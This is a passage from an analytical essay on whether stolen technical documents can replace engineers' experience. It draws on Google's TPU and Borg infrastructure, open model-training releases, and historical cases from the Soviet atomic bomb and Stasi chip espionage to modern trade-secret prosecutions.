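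Similarly, the mirrors turn in milliseconds, but rearranging the cubes takes about ten seconds, according to Google's first paper on its Gemini models, which HackerNoon has reposted. Both numbers are correct, but an engineer who planned around the first would underestimate how long rearranging the cubes takes.

Users also choose the shape of the network for each job and how to divide the model among the chips. An automated search found an arrangement for a language model on 512 chips that ran 2.3 times as fast as a novice's. It also found one for GPT-3 that ran 1.2 times as fast as an expert's. Because the models were different, these figures don't measure exactly how much the expert's experience helped, but they suggest that it helped a lot and that a search could still improve on it. A rival with working chips could run such a search without hiring the expert.

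### The compiler

Google's compiler, XLA, turns a description of a neural network's operations into the programs that the chips run. Much of its source code is public. A design document can specify what each chip instruction does and how the compiler should divide up the work, but which improvements are worth making depends on the models people run, which keep changing.

Jouppi and colleagues give the example of a Google recommendation model that had 43 releases in five years, about one every six weeks. Over that time it ran on five different TPU products, and its number of weights more than quadrupled. By the end, a compiler document from the first year would have described how to handle a model that no longer existed.

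A capable team can miss a lot in its own system, even when it has all the documents, all the code and the people who wrote them. Google's engineers had already tuned the same model by hand and with a general search program, but the SparseCores still sat idle about a quarter of the time because the other half of the chip had more to do. A search program that took the chip's design into account moved work between the two and made the model more than 10 percent faster. Jouppi and colleagues write that an improvement of that size had historically taken a team of more than ten experts about half a year.

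A program may run slowly even if its code has no faults. *ML Fleet Efficiency*, a 2026 study of Google's TPUs, found that performance depended on factors including the hardware, the model's structure, the supply of data, the compiler and the scheduler. An engineer with only the compiler's documents could spend weeks improving code when the delay came from the data supply.

Google has tried to teach outsiders some of this in *How to Scale Your Model*, an online book from 2025 that explains how TPUs work and communicate, and how to divide a model among thousands of them. Readers learn to estimate what a model should cost to train and how much memory it will need. This helps in finding faults, because an engineer who knows how fast a program should run will notice when it runs too slowly. The book says in its introduction that much of deep learning "still boils down to alchemy", but argues that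 making a model run efficiently doesn't have to.

The book is for people who use TPUs, not people who want to build them. Its last part covers how to measure and debug programs with Google's tools, according to Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs*. A reader can practise on rented TPUs with a working compiler. A rival building its own chip would have neither, although the general method of calculation would still apply. The book's specific answers might not, because Jouppi and colleagues expect that the best arrangement for a language model on Nvidia's chips could be very different from the best one on TPUs.

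Even outsiders with access to TPUs have taken time to learn what the chips can do. In 2026, more than a decade after Google began using TPUs, the research firm SemiAnalysis published what it called the first third-party results for running trained models on them. The firm wanted to know how much of Google's advantage other companies could get, which suggests that the chips' specifications had not settled the question.

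### The scheduler

Google had used its general scheduler, Borg, for more than ten years when *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) described it. Borg managed machines in groups, typically of about 10,000. For each task, it finds the machines with enough room, scores them, and picks one of the best.

The paper contains some valuable negative know-how about the scoring. Borg first spread tasks evenly across machines, which left room for sudden bursts of work but made it hard to find space for large tasks. The opposite method, packing each machine as full as possible, leaves whole machines free but causes trouble when someone has underestimated what a task needs. Google settled on a mixture that tries not to strand resources, such as spare memory on a machine with no spare processor time. This mixture packed tasks 3 to 5 percent more efficiently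 than filling machines up.

A reader can therefore skip two poor methods and work toward a third. But Verma and colleagues do not say how much weight to give each consideration, and the right weights would depend on the tasks anyway.

Google chose another important setting by testing different values on a live system. Borg lends out memory and processor time that programs have reserved but are not using, keeping a safety margin in case those programs need more. Engineers cut the margin sharply on one group of machines for a week, set it halfway between the original and reduced levels for the next week, and then restored it. Programs ran out of memory slightly more often in both weeks. The engineers decided that the savings justified the halfway setting and extended it to other machines.

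Somebody who stole the configuration file would get that setting without running the experiment. It would suit a company where programs' needs were misjudged about as often as at Google. Any other company could use it as a sensible starting point for the same experiment. Either company would have many more settings to check, since Borg's configuration language has about 230 parameters and Google's employees have written tens of millions of lines in it. Verma and colleagues admit that having so many parameters makes Borg harder for occasional users, which is why Google built tools that find suitable settings by experiment.

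Borg also relies on other internal systems. It records where each task is running in Chubby and keeps a history of events in Infrastore, and its users monitor their jobs through Sigma. Google had also modified the part of Linux that allocates processor time. An outsider would need substitutes for all of these.

Fauxmaster, a simulator that contains a complete copy of Borg's central program, is perhaps the most useful of the internal tools. Engineers can load a saved record of a past failure and step through it, or check whether a planned change would force important jobs off their machines. A reader of the paper learns only that such a tool is worth building. A thief who had the simulator and the saved records could study Google's past failures without having been there, which is about as close as files come to replacing experience.

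When TPUs arrived, Google had to connect Borg to the optical network. Zu and colleagues describe a second program, the Pod Manager, that does this. When Borg proposes a set of cubes, the Pod Manager turns the mirrors to connect them, or rejects the proposal if a connection is faulty. Both programs depend on a database that describes every rack, switch and cable. A stolen copy would describe Google's buildings, so a rival would have to make its own database and correct it each time a technician moved a cable.

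### Who built from Google's papers

Kubernetes, the best-known descendant of Borg, is free software from Google that companies use to run programs across many machines. It is poor evidence that outsiders can work from documents, because Verma and colleagues write that many of the engineers who built Borg were also building Kubernetes. Those engineers used their experience to avoid some of Borg's mistakes. For example, all the tasks on a Borg machine share one network address, which causes constant complications. Kubernetes therefore gives each group of programs its own address.

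Kubernetes did not come from the Borg paper either. The Next Platform dates its launch to the summer of 2014, and the paper appeared in April 2015. High Scalability's *Paper* quotes Joe Beda, one of the founders of Kubernetes, welcoming the Borg paper as an explanation of many of the project's decisions. For most of a year, then, outsiders could run the Kubernetes code without having much of the reasoning behind it. *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes*, an article by Google engineers, describes how each of the company's three systems strongly influenced the next.

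Former employees also helped at Twitter. Ben Hindman had started a system called Mesos as a graduate student at Berkeley, and according to MacSurfer's *You Want to Build an Empire Like Google's?*, he worked on it at Twitter with several former Google engineers. Twitter's Aurora, a scheduler that runs on top of Mesos, has a configuration language similar to Borg's. Aurora's builders probably remembered Borg's language rather than learning it from the paper by Verma and colleagues, which already mentions Aurora.

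Nomad, a scheduler from the software company HashiCorp, is a better test. HashiCorp's *Scheduling workloads* describes its design as "heavily inspired" by Google's papers on Borg and on Omega, an experimental successor. HashiCorp also credited well-tested libraries from its earlier distributed-systems products when it introduced Nomad. So an outside company built a useful scheduler from published descriptions, and it already had substitutes for some of the internal systems Borg relies on. This is what the absorptive-capacity view predicts. It does not show that Nomad equals Borg, since HashiCorp wanted a scheduler that was simple to use and never had to run Google's mix of work.

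Earlier papers were at least as useful to outsiders. According to High Scalability, Google's descriptions of MapReduce, a method for processing data on many machines, and Bigtable, a database, led to many open-source copies. Programmers outside Google wrote Hadoop, the best known of these.

Several large companies built their own cluster management systems without any description of Borg. Alibaba has run its system, Fuxi, since 2009. Verma and colleagues thought Microsoft's Apollo ran on clusters about as large as Google's and could probably start tasks at a higher rate. These companies had the same problem as Google and thousands of engineers to work on it. Borg's documents would have saved them some time but evidently weren't necessary.

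All these successes are in software. A company that wants Google's optical switches has to make or buy them before it can find out what the paper omitted.

### Keeping the cluster running

An operations document can list possible failures and how to respond to them, but engineers learn how often each failure happens, and its warning signs, by running the machines. Zu and colleagues publish daily failure rates for TPU v4. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those rates, assuming that failures are independent and that optical links fail at the same rate as cables. Google has built dozens of these clusters, and the final column assumes 24.

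| Part | Number in a cluster | Share that fails each day | Time between failures, one cluster | Time between failures, 24 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine with four TPUs | 1,024 | 0.08% | 29 hours | 73 minutes |
| Optical link | 6,144 | 0.005% | 3 days | 3 hours |
| Optical switch | 48 | 0.04% | 52 days | 2 days |

A rival with a single cluster would see machines fail almost every day and would soon become good at replacing them. It might wait two months for its first switch failure, the most serious of the three kinds of failure because each switch connects to every cube. By then, Google's operators could have seen about two dozen switch failures on other clusters. Stolen repair records would narrow this gap in experience more than design documents would.

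Much of Google's response is in software. A program on every machine checks the chips and links continuously, and another runs a small sample job before each real one. Both compare their measurements with thresholds, which Zu and colleagues do not publish. A thief might find the thresholds in a configuration file, but those values would be set for healthy links made from Google's parts. Operators using another supplier's parts would have to record many failures to learn which readings come before one.

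The software sends broken hardware for repair, where technicians help when automatic diagnosis is not enough. It can also route data around a failed switch, though in Google's measurements this slowed jobs by 0.5 to 8.6 percent. The owners of about 5 percent of training jobs turn rerouting off because they would rather have a job stop than have its speed change unpredictably. An outsider reading the code would see the option to turn it off but might never guess why anyone did.

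Google changed the design after the clusters were running. Zu and colleagues mention in passing that it replaced parts in its optical switches across all its clusters to make the switches more reliable. Anyone who had copied the original drawings would have built the less reliable version, and would then have had to discover the weakness themselves or steal the revised files.

Published research on failures does not fill these gaps well. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024), which drew on two of Meta's clusters, observed that despite decades of research, it remained unclear how failures affect jobs of different sizes. A team that has only run small jobs therefore cannot simply look up how failures will affect a large one.

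Meta's history shows how quickly operators can turn experience into software. In 2022 it released the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, a language model, on 992 Nvidia chips. They restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months. In 2024, when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. Only three interruptions in that period needed much manual work. The two counts of manual work are not strictly comparable, but operators seem to have stepped in far less often on the later cluster, even though it had about sixteen times as many chips.

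This helps a thief who steals the newer software, much as it would help one who stole ByteDance's. Unlike most design documents, the logbook also lets an engineer see what the team suspected each time the training went wrong and what it tried next, including the remedies that failed.

Operators also have to decide before anything breaks how many machines to keep as spares. When Google trained Gemini Ultra, it held back a few cubes of chips in each cluster so that it could replace broken machines quickly and do maintenance in rotation. Extra spares leave expensive chips idle, but with too few the training job has to wait for repairs. The right number depends on how often machines fail and how long technicians take to fix them, both of which a new operator can only estimate at first.

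### Recipes that leave out less

Some organizations now publish nearly everything they know about training a model. The most complete example is *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. Ai2 released models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, along with what it calls the entire "model flow", which includes the training data, the code, the software it depends on, the logs, and checkpoints from every stage.

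Unlike a design document, the checkpoints let an outsider who follows the recipe compare a half-trained model with Ai2's at the same point in training. If the two differ, something has gone wrong, and the logs may help the outsider work out when. The outsider therefore has a series of working originals to inspect, whereas Nelson and Winter's imitator had none.

The release also fills several of the gaps that make stolen files hard to use. Its users don't have to guess which version of a document is current or hunt for a missing internal library. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on the previous generation of models, describes a similar release and lists stable infrastructure among the contributions needed for competitive models. Such practical knowledge used to pass mostly by word of mouth, because researchers got little credit for publishing it.

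Some of the same people, including Faeze Brahman, Hamish Ivison and Nathan Lambert, worked on both generations of Ai2's models, so Ai2's progress between them doesn't test whether outsiders can use the recipe. A better test came in 2024, when the chip company AMD used the code from the first OLMo models to train a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 64 of its own chips. The recipe evidently worked for a different team, though Ai2 had already run the code on similar AMD chips. AMD was also a capable recipient, since it makes AI chips, and 64 chips are few enough that many of the faults described above would seldom appear.

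Recipes like these are also written for readers who already have working chips, a compiler that supports them and a network that stays up. Somebody who wanted to train a model on rented Nvidia chips could therefore learn a great deal from them, legally and for free, but they would be of no use to somebody building a TPU from stolen specifications until the machine ran.

Even when the machines work, a team that knows its recipe well can run into unexpected problems when it trains a larger model. In 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published a long training guide based on its work on SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters that it trained on 384 Nvidia chips. The engineers first tested their choices in small experiments. After training on about a trillion tokens, they compared the model with their previous, smaller one and found that it was doing worse than it should.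 The code that split the model across chips had caused the problem by mistakenly starting each part from the same random numbers. The previous model had been small enough not to need splitting, so the mistake had never affected it. The engineers restarted the training from the beginning.

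## Espionage that obtained papers without the engineers

Spies have obtained a great deal of material that, unlike what Ai2 and Google published, nobody meant to release. It is usually hard to find out what the recipients did with it. Kao and Tadepalli could link only 27 of their 164 espionage cases to a publicly traded recipient. In many of the others, the thief planned to found a start-up, as Ding did, or to give the material to a firm too small to appear in financial databases.

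Older cases are easier to study, because archives have opened and some participants have talked. The table compares Britain with three recipients of other countries' designs. Britain lost American help in 1946, but it had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

| Recipient | What it had | Its own ability | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
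| Soviet Union | Spies' reports on the American bomb | Strong physicists, enormous resources | Bomb test in August 1949 | 4 years from the start of the crash programme |
| Britain | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | Strong physicists, far fewer resources | Bomb test in October 1952 | 5 years 9 months from the government's decision |
| Libya | Designs, parts and some complete machines for enriching uranium | Very few trained engineers | No enriched uranium | Gave up about 6 years after the first deliveries |
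| East Germany | Western chip designs, samples and equipment | Experienced, but years behind | A one-megabit chip in September 1988, never competitive | About 2 years from the political decision |

### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union had good nuclear physicists before it had any American secrets. Two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, wrote papers on nuclear chain reactions in 1939 and 1940. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, argues in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that these scientists could have gone ahead without any intelligence from spies, though more slowly.

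The first important document to reach Moscow, in October 1941, was a British government report which concluded that an atomic bomb was possible. A spy in London had passed it to the Soviet embassy. For about a year, nobody in Moscow acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, thought the information was so good that it might be a trap. In late 1942 Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead the bomb project, read the report. He could judge whether it was genuine, which Beria could not, and he wrote that it was clearly the work of very good physicists and that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

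The most useful information came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), had worked at Los Alamos since 1944 as part of the British delegation. He sent a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and reported a property of plutonium that Soviet scientists had been unable to measure because they had none. Other spies at Los Alamos also helped, including the engineer Oscar Seborer, whom two historians identified some 70 years later (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project*, 2019).

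Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had decided to copy the American design because they were under pressure to work fast. Their staff still had to redo the work behind it, because Kurchatov could not tell most of them where his information came from and so could not announce that somebody had already solved a problem. Some believed another Soviet group was working on the same questions, and others credited Kurchatov with remarkable intuition. Repeating the work took time, but it presumably left the team better able to deal with faults than following instructions alone would have.

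The reports helped much less with producing the plutonium and uranium. Kurchatov had promised a bomb for 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that they would miss the date. Technical problems closed the first plutonium reactor for a year, and the uranium plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. In August 1945 the government did not know where it would get enough ore. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half of them mining or looking for uranium. Stolen papers had shortened the design work, but the date of the test seems to have depended more on mines and factories.

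Estimates of the time saved are rough. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) cites Holloway's view that the secrets saved months or even years, and quotes Kurchatov as saying that espionage had provided "very important guidelines". The Federation of American Scientists puts the saving at about two years, "according to some estimates". Soviet scientists also found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town in 1945, which Kurchatov thought had saved them a year on their first experimental reactor. If his estimate and the two-year estimate are both right, the uranium saved about half as much time as the espionage.

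American forecasts made before the Soviet test in 1949 can sometimes serve as a guess at how long the work would have taken without spies. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 assessment that the Soviet Union would need five years to build a bomb, which meant about 1951. In 1948 the physicist Arthur Compton thought 1952 was the earliest likely date and said that even 1970 would not surprise him. The 1946 forecast was two years too late, which matches the usual estimate of how much time the spies saved. The match proves little, because the forecasters did not know how much Stalin was willing to spend.

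The Soviet programme also had help from people, so it is not a pure test of what papers alone can transfer. About 200 German specialists went to the Soviet Union after the war, some to work on uranium enrichment. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, was a key figure in setting up the plant that made uranium metal for the reactors, and received the country's highest honour after the test. None of the Germans had worked at Los Alamos, but some were practitioners in a part of the work that the spies' reports covered poorly. Soviet intelligence officers could also take questions back to Fuchs, which would have been impossible with stolen documents alone.

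Russians have argued bitterly over who deserves credit for the Soviet bomb. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov reject the claim by some former intelligence officers that spies, not physicists, were responsible for it. Neither Khariton nor the officers were neutral, but his account is easier to believe because he admitted copying the American design.

### The British bomb

If experienced people are worth more than papers, Britain should have built a bomb faster than the Soviet Union. About two dozen scientists from the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, and one of them, William Penney, led the design of the British bomb. The government decided to build it in January 1947, a few months after an American law ended cooperation, and Penney's team tested it off the Australian coast on 3 October 1952. Britain also had Fuchs, who had sent Moscow its best reports. He returned from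 Los Alamos in 1946 and worked at Harwell, the British atomic research laboratory, until his arrest in 1950.

Britain had no project on the Soviet scale, so its later date doesn't mean that papers are better than people. Stalin had told Kurchatov to spare no expense, while Britain was short of money, materials and engineers after the war. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a study that draws on Russian publications, describes hundreds of institutes, design offices and factories working on what had become the Soviet Union's first priority.

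The British scientists had also learned only part of the job. Penney and his colleagues knew how to design a bomb, but the Americans had kept them out of Hanford, where the United States made its plutonium. They had little more first-hand experience of producing plutonium in large reactors than Kurchatov's team had, and the British test, like the Soviet one, had to wait until the country had made enough. A company that hired Google's chip designers might similarly lack experience in running ten thousand chips.

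Nobody can say how much the papers or the people helped without knowing how fast the Soviet Union would have built a bomb with Penney's team, or how fast Britain would have built one with the budget Stalin gave his program.

### A stolen mistake

Fuchs also sent Moscow early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb. *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (Holloway, 1996) summarizes a history of the bomb's development by German Goncharov, a Russian weapons scientist with access to a closed presidential archive. According to Goncharov, Fuchs's reports first interested the Soviet government in the weapon, but the design they described did not work.

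By 1950 American physicists had discovered that the design Fuchs passed on would fail, and in early 1951 they found a better approach. Soviet scientists kept trying to make the old design work until early 1954. Fuchs could not have warned them in his reports from Los Alamos, because nobody there yet knew that it would fail. In 1952 the physicist Hans Bethe predicted that anyone who started from Fuchs's information would fail in the same way. His colleague Edward Teller disagreed, arguing that the Soviet Union could have reached the better idea by improving the old one.

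Fuchs had passed on one idea that later became essential, though neither the Soviets nor the Americans saw its importance in the late 1940s. Goncharov concludes that by 1950 the two countries had about the same number of ideas to work with, partly because of the spying and partly because Soviet scientists had developed some themselves. In August 1953 Soviet scientists tested a first hydrogen bomb of their own design, while other work on the American design continued.

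A stolen file therefore contains only the negative know-how recorded before the theft. Someone who steals the plans for a chip still in development may copy a mistake that its designers find six months later. A strong team can pursue other designs at the same time, as the Soviet scientists did, but a small company might put all its money into the stolen design.

### Libya and the Khan network

Libya had money but hardly any experienced engineers. A smuggling network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold it centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, along with the documents and parts needed to make more. One centrifuge enriches very little uranium, so a plant needs thousands of them, and much of the difficulty is getting them to work together.

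In December 2003 Libya announced it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency examined what it had bought. They reported in 2004 that Libya had received 20 complete centrifuges in 1997, with parts for about 200 more. Libya had successfully tested one centrifuge by late 2000 and then began assembling small groups of them, but said it had never put uranium into them. It had also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type. Large shipments of parts for these began to arrive in late 2002, but without the rotors, the spinning parts that are hardest to make.

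The network had also supplied documents on weapon design. Libya told the inspectors that it had nobody competent to evaluate them and would have had to ask the supplier for help. Kurchatov, by contrast, could evaluate a secret report by reading it.

In *Unclear Physics* (2016), a history of the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programmes, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer blames Libya's failure to build a bomb on the weakness of its state. Muammar Gaddafi had undermined the ordinary institutions of government, which left the country poorly equipped to plan and manage a large technical project. On this account, hiring a few foreign experts would not have been enough, because Libya also lacked an organization for them to work in.

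Libya could do little with what it bought, but its case is weaker evidence about documents than it might seem, because the order was incomplete when Libya gave up and Western governments had intercepted a shipload of parts two months earlier. Nobody knows whether the Libyans could have run the plant if everything had arrived. They had 20 complete machines for six years and produced no enriched uranium, which gives little reason to think they were close. Zhisuan might have done no better with a warehouse of TPUs, though it could have hired programmers in Shanghai.

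### East Germany's one-megabit chip

East German engineers were much better prepared than Libya's. By 1970 they had obtained and taken apart more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360, and by 1973 the state company Robotron was building 80 to 100 computers a year. In a *Science* magazine report reproduced by OODA Loop, the historian Kristie Macrakis counts copying the IBM 360 among East Germany's early successes.

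These engineers had an original to inspect, and they were copying a machine that IBM had announced in 1964. A factory that builds fewer than a hundred computers a year can also spend time correcting each one. A memory-chip factory has to make very large numbers of tiny parts cheaply, and its workers cannot repair the bad ones by hand.

In 1977 the Central Committee of East Germany's ruling party learned that the country was up to nine years behind in microelectronics. *On the way to world class* (Marotz, 2021) describes how the country responded with industrial espionage and billions in research spending. The main goal became a one-megabit memory chip, which could hold about 35 typewritten pages. Jungle World traces the decisive push to a Politburo decision in 1986.

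That November Wolfgang Biermann, the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena, asked the Stasi, the East German security ministry, for documents on such a chip and samples of it. Macrakis traced his request through the Stasi's records, in a passage that Glitz and Meyersson quote. One informant supplied information on making highly integrated circuits on 27 May 1988. A sample memory chip followed on 22 June. On 3 September a source code-named "Joker" obtained the technology for the one-megabit chip. Nine days later, at a ceremony in Berlin, the Politburo received East Germany's own version, the U61000.

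Joker's delivery came too late to help with the chip at the ceremony, and the other two arrived less than four months before it. Earlier thefts may have helped more, but the engineers must have done much of the work themselves. The later material could still have been useful for production, which was the main difficulty. By then, Western companies were developing four-megabit chips.

*Out of Sight* (Zatlin, 2008) follows the career of Gerhardt Ronneberger, a trade official and spy who obtained chip and microprocessor designs from Toshiba. Zatlin concludes that even these designs did not matter in the end, because East German industry could not use them.

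A deal that Ronneberger reported in July 1985 illustrates the problem. A South Korean company offered to sell East Germany 50,000 64-kilobit memory chips, each with a sixteenth of the capacity of the later chip, for 2.70 to 3.20 marks apiece, while East Germany's own manufacturer charged 5.50 to 6.50. The Koreans even agreed to print an East German company's name on the chips, and Ronneberger's colleague let slip during the negotiations that the main purpose was to "save face before the Politburo".

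East Germany evidently had a design for the 64-kilobit chip, since it was already making one, but it could not make the chip as cheaply. A common reason for such a difference is yield, the share of finished chips that work. Suppose a factory spends 2,000 marks processing a disc of silicon that holds 100 chips. Each working chip costs 40 marks if 50 of them work, but 400 marks if only five do. A factory with a perfect stolen copy of the design can still have a low yield and a high cost per chip.

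To raise the yield, a factory needs clean air, very pure chemicals, precise machines, and engineers who can work out which of many steps is causing the faults. East Germany had trouble getting some of these for reasons unrelated to know-how. The Western embargo prohibited the sale of advanced chip-making equipment to communist countries, so the Stasi had to smuggle it in. East Germany couldn't easily order spare parts for smuggled machines or ask the manufacturers to send engineers, so the embargo also cut it off from practitioners who routinely visited other chip factories. South Korean companies could buy machines openly. They also sold to a much larger market, so they could spread their costs over more chips and learn from more mistakes.

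Prices for one older chip cannot separate these causes. The best evidence that the embargo was not the whole explanation is Macrakis's work in the Stasi archives. In *Seduced by Secrets*, she argues that the Stasi collected technology effectively but East Germany had difficulty integrating it, and that the weak economy was only one reason. In her view, the Stasi overestimated what secrets could do. Gudrais (2008), in *The Seductions of Snooping*, reports Macrakis's conclusion that East Germany would have been wiser to invest in its own innovation, especially in fast-moving fields such as computing.

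Markus Wolf, the Stasi's former foreign intelligence chief, claimed instead that his service's work had given East German technology "a powerful stimulus". He had an obvious interest in saying so, and even if he was right, the industry could still have been uncompetitive.

A company with stolen TPU designs would have one advantage over Carl Zeiss Jena if it could pay an established chip factory to make the chips, because the factory's engineers would bring their own experience of raising yields. If export rules barred the company from using the best factories, its position would be closer to East Germany's.

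### The average return on Stasi espionage

Macrakis and Zatlin study particular agents, companies and projects, while Glitz and Meyersson tried to measure the effect of the whole operation. Their 2017 draft describes how they used the Stasi's electronic catalogue of scientific and technical information, which recorded 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Half the informants supplied four items or fewer, while one at the East German embassy in Washington supplied 5,344.

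The catalogue listed each item's date, source and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson sorted the 2,000 most common keywords into 16 industries and used them to classify 151,627 items. About two-thirds of these items concerned computers, office machines and electronics.

They then compared the flow of information with changes in productivity, meaning output adjusted for the number of workers and the amount of equipment. If espionage helped, West Germany's lead in an industry should have shrunk after unusually many items arrived. The comparison covered three years of arrivals and the following three years of productivity. They also accounted for lasting differences between industries, events that affected all industries, the size of the lead at the start, and patent applications in both countries.

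On average, 1.5 items arrived for every million euros of an industry's output over three years. Another 1.4 items per million euros, a typical variation, reduced the ratio of West to East German productivity by about 7 percent. ITIF (2022) gives a slightly larger figure for the published version of the study.

The Stasi might have concentrated on industries that were going to catch up anyway. To check, Glitz and Meyersson looked separately at information that they could predict from where informants already worked in 1970, before the Stasi could react to later events. They also used the loss of productive informants, many of whom had probably retired or changed jobs. Both methods gave larger effects, but the differences were not statistically significant. When they replaced East Germany with 18 other countries, which received none of the information, they found no similar catching up.

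The total effect is less certain. In 1989 West German industry was about 2.9 times as productive as East German industry. The draft of Glitz and Meyersson's article implies that the ratio would have been about 3.1 without espionage, while the effect in the version published in 2020 implies 3.3. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) values the published effect at roughly 10 billion euros a year, while the draft gave 4.6 billion. Because the estimate roughly doubled between versions, its direction is more reliable than its exact size.

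Stasi evaluators rated only 2.8 percent of items as "very valuable", and one such item had roughly 70 times the estimated effect of items in general. But items with low ratings also seemed to help more than average ones, so either the ratings or the estimates are not entirely reliable.

An extra item helped the industries closest to the West German level about twelve times as much as those furthest behind, where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. This casts doubt on the draft's estimate that, without espionage, West German productivity in electronics would have been 6.6 times East Germany's in 1989, rather than about 5.2 times. The estimate applies the same average effect to every item, whichever industry received it. Electronics was one of the industries furthest behind, so the enormous collection of electronic secrets may have helped a good deal less than the estimate suggests.

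The draft's evidence that espionage crowded out East Germany's own research comes from patent applications, because there were no consistent figures for research spending by industry. An extra 1.4 items per million euros of output went with a fall in later applications equal to about half the East German average. Engineers may have done less research, or they may have worked just as hard on adapting Western designs, which left them with little that was new enough to patent. Macrakis supports the first explanation, since she thinks easy access to secrets discouraged investment in research.

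The Stasi estimated that by the end of the 1980s the information was worth more than 1.5 billion East German marks a year. Its foreign intelligence service spent 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks a year on operations. On these figures, the information was worth far more than it cost to obtain, but the budget leaves out what factories spent trying to use it, which ran into billions for microelectronics.

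Glitz and Meyersson call the programme a success, while Macrakis considers it largely a failure, mostly because they judge it by different standards. Meyersson told *Science* that espionage is "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader", and Macrakis said the history of East German computing confirmed this.

The average is good evidence that stolen information can help a country run established industries better, even when few of the original engineers come with it. Excluding electronics barely changes the estimate, so the result does not depend on computers and is weak evidence about the most advanced chips. A factory that adopts a ten-year-old Western process becomes more productive but remains far from the frontier.

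The study also counts documents, samples and equipment together, and does not compare industries that had help from Western engineers with industries that had none. So it cannot show what those engineers would have added. Its figure for electronics covers everything from office machines to memory chips, so it could have improved because of cheaper typewriters in the year the one-megabit chip ran into trouble.

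## Cases in which engineers moved as well as files

East German factories had to manage mostly without the engineers who designed what the Stasi stole. In many later thefts, the company that wanted the files also hired an engineer. If the company needed that engineer to use the files, that supports the view that know-how stays with people.

But a company may have simpler reasons to hire a thief than needing the thief's know-how. An employee already has permission to open the files, so recruiting one is easier than breaking into a network, and a salary is a convenient way to pay. A hire also makes the theft easier to notice. A company that loses an engineer to a competitor can check what the engineer downloaded in the last few weeks, whereas it may never discover a hacker who copied the same files. The number of known thefts that came with a hire is therefore weak evidence that the files alone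 would not have been enough. What the engineers did in their new jobs and what their new employers then made are better evidence.

| Recipient | Files | Engineers | In court | What it made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinovel | AMSC's source code for turbine controls | One from AMSC | Company convicted, 2018 | Turbines that ran the stolen code |
| Pangang | DuPont's documents on a pigment process | Two retired DuPont employees | Sellers convicted, 2014 | Unclear |
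| Hytera | Thousands of Motorola files, including source code | Three from Motorola | Jury found the company liable, 2020 | Radios that worked like Motorola's |
| GuoLi | Philips' X-ray tube designs | At least three from Philips | One engineer convicted and two pleaded guilty; company not yet arraigned | X-ray tubes |
| UMC and Fujian Jinhua | Over 900 Micron files | Three from Micron | UMC pleaded guilty, 2020; Jinhua acquitted, 2024 | Very little |
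| CXMT | Samsung's memory-chip process | Several from Samsung | South Korean courts convicted engineers | Current memory chips |

### Turbine code and a white pigment

The American company AMSC sold the Chinese wind turbine maker Sinovel the technology that regulates the flow of electricity from a turbine to the grid. In 2011 Sinovel recruited Dejan Karabasevic, who worked for AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. According to the prosecutors' account in Coalition for Prosperous America's *China’s Sinovel convicted in U.S. of trade-secret theft*, he secretly copied the source code for part of the control system. Sinovel then compiled its own software from the code and ran it in several turbines in Massachusetts.

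A jury convicted Sinovel of trade secret theft after an 11-day trial, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*. Sinovel had argued that there was no evidence that Karabasevic took the code without permission, and that it had dropped AMSC because AMSC broke their contract, according to WGBH's *It Was a Company With a Lot of Promise* (2018).

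The conditions for using stolen code were about as favourable here as one could find. Sinovel already built turbines and had been running AMSC's equipment in them, so it had working originals to inspect and lacked only the source code. In 2013 the U.S. Department of Justice charged two Sinovel employees, a technology manager and the deputy director of research and development, who could presumably understand what Karabasevic sent them.

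He had led AMSC's automation engineers in Austria, and according to AMSC, he also adapted the code for Sinovel's turbines. A good programmer without his experience could probably have done the same work eventually, but a mistake in turbine software can damage the turbine, so Sinovel had good reason to want someone who knew the code.

The theft cost AMSC an estimated $800 million, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese wind turbine maker found guilty of stealing US trade secrets* (2018). Most of that was business AMSC lost when Sinovel stopped ordering from it, so the figure does not measure how much know-how the code contained. Sinovel paid a $1.5 million fine and $57.5 million to settle with AMSC, according to MarineLink, for a total of about 7 percent of the estimated loss.

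The DuPont case involved a whole factory. DuPont led the world in making titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, plastics and paper, by a method called the chloride route. Walter Liew, a Californian businessman, signed contracts with Chinese state-owned companies to help them use this method. He had never worked for DuPont, so he hired two of its retired employees, Robert Maegerle and Tim Spitler, as consultants. According to JD Supra's *Conviction for Economic Espionage*, both had experience of DuPont's titanium dioxide business.

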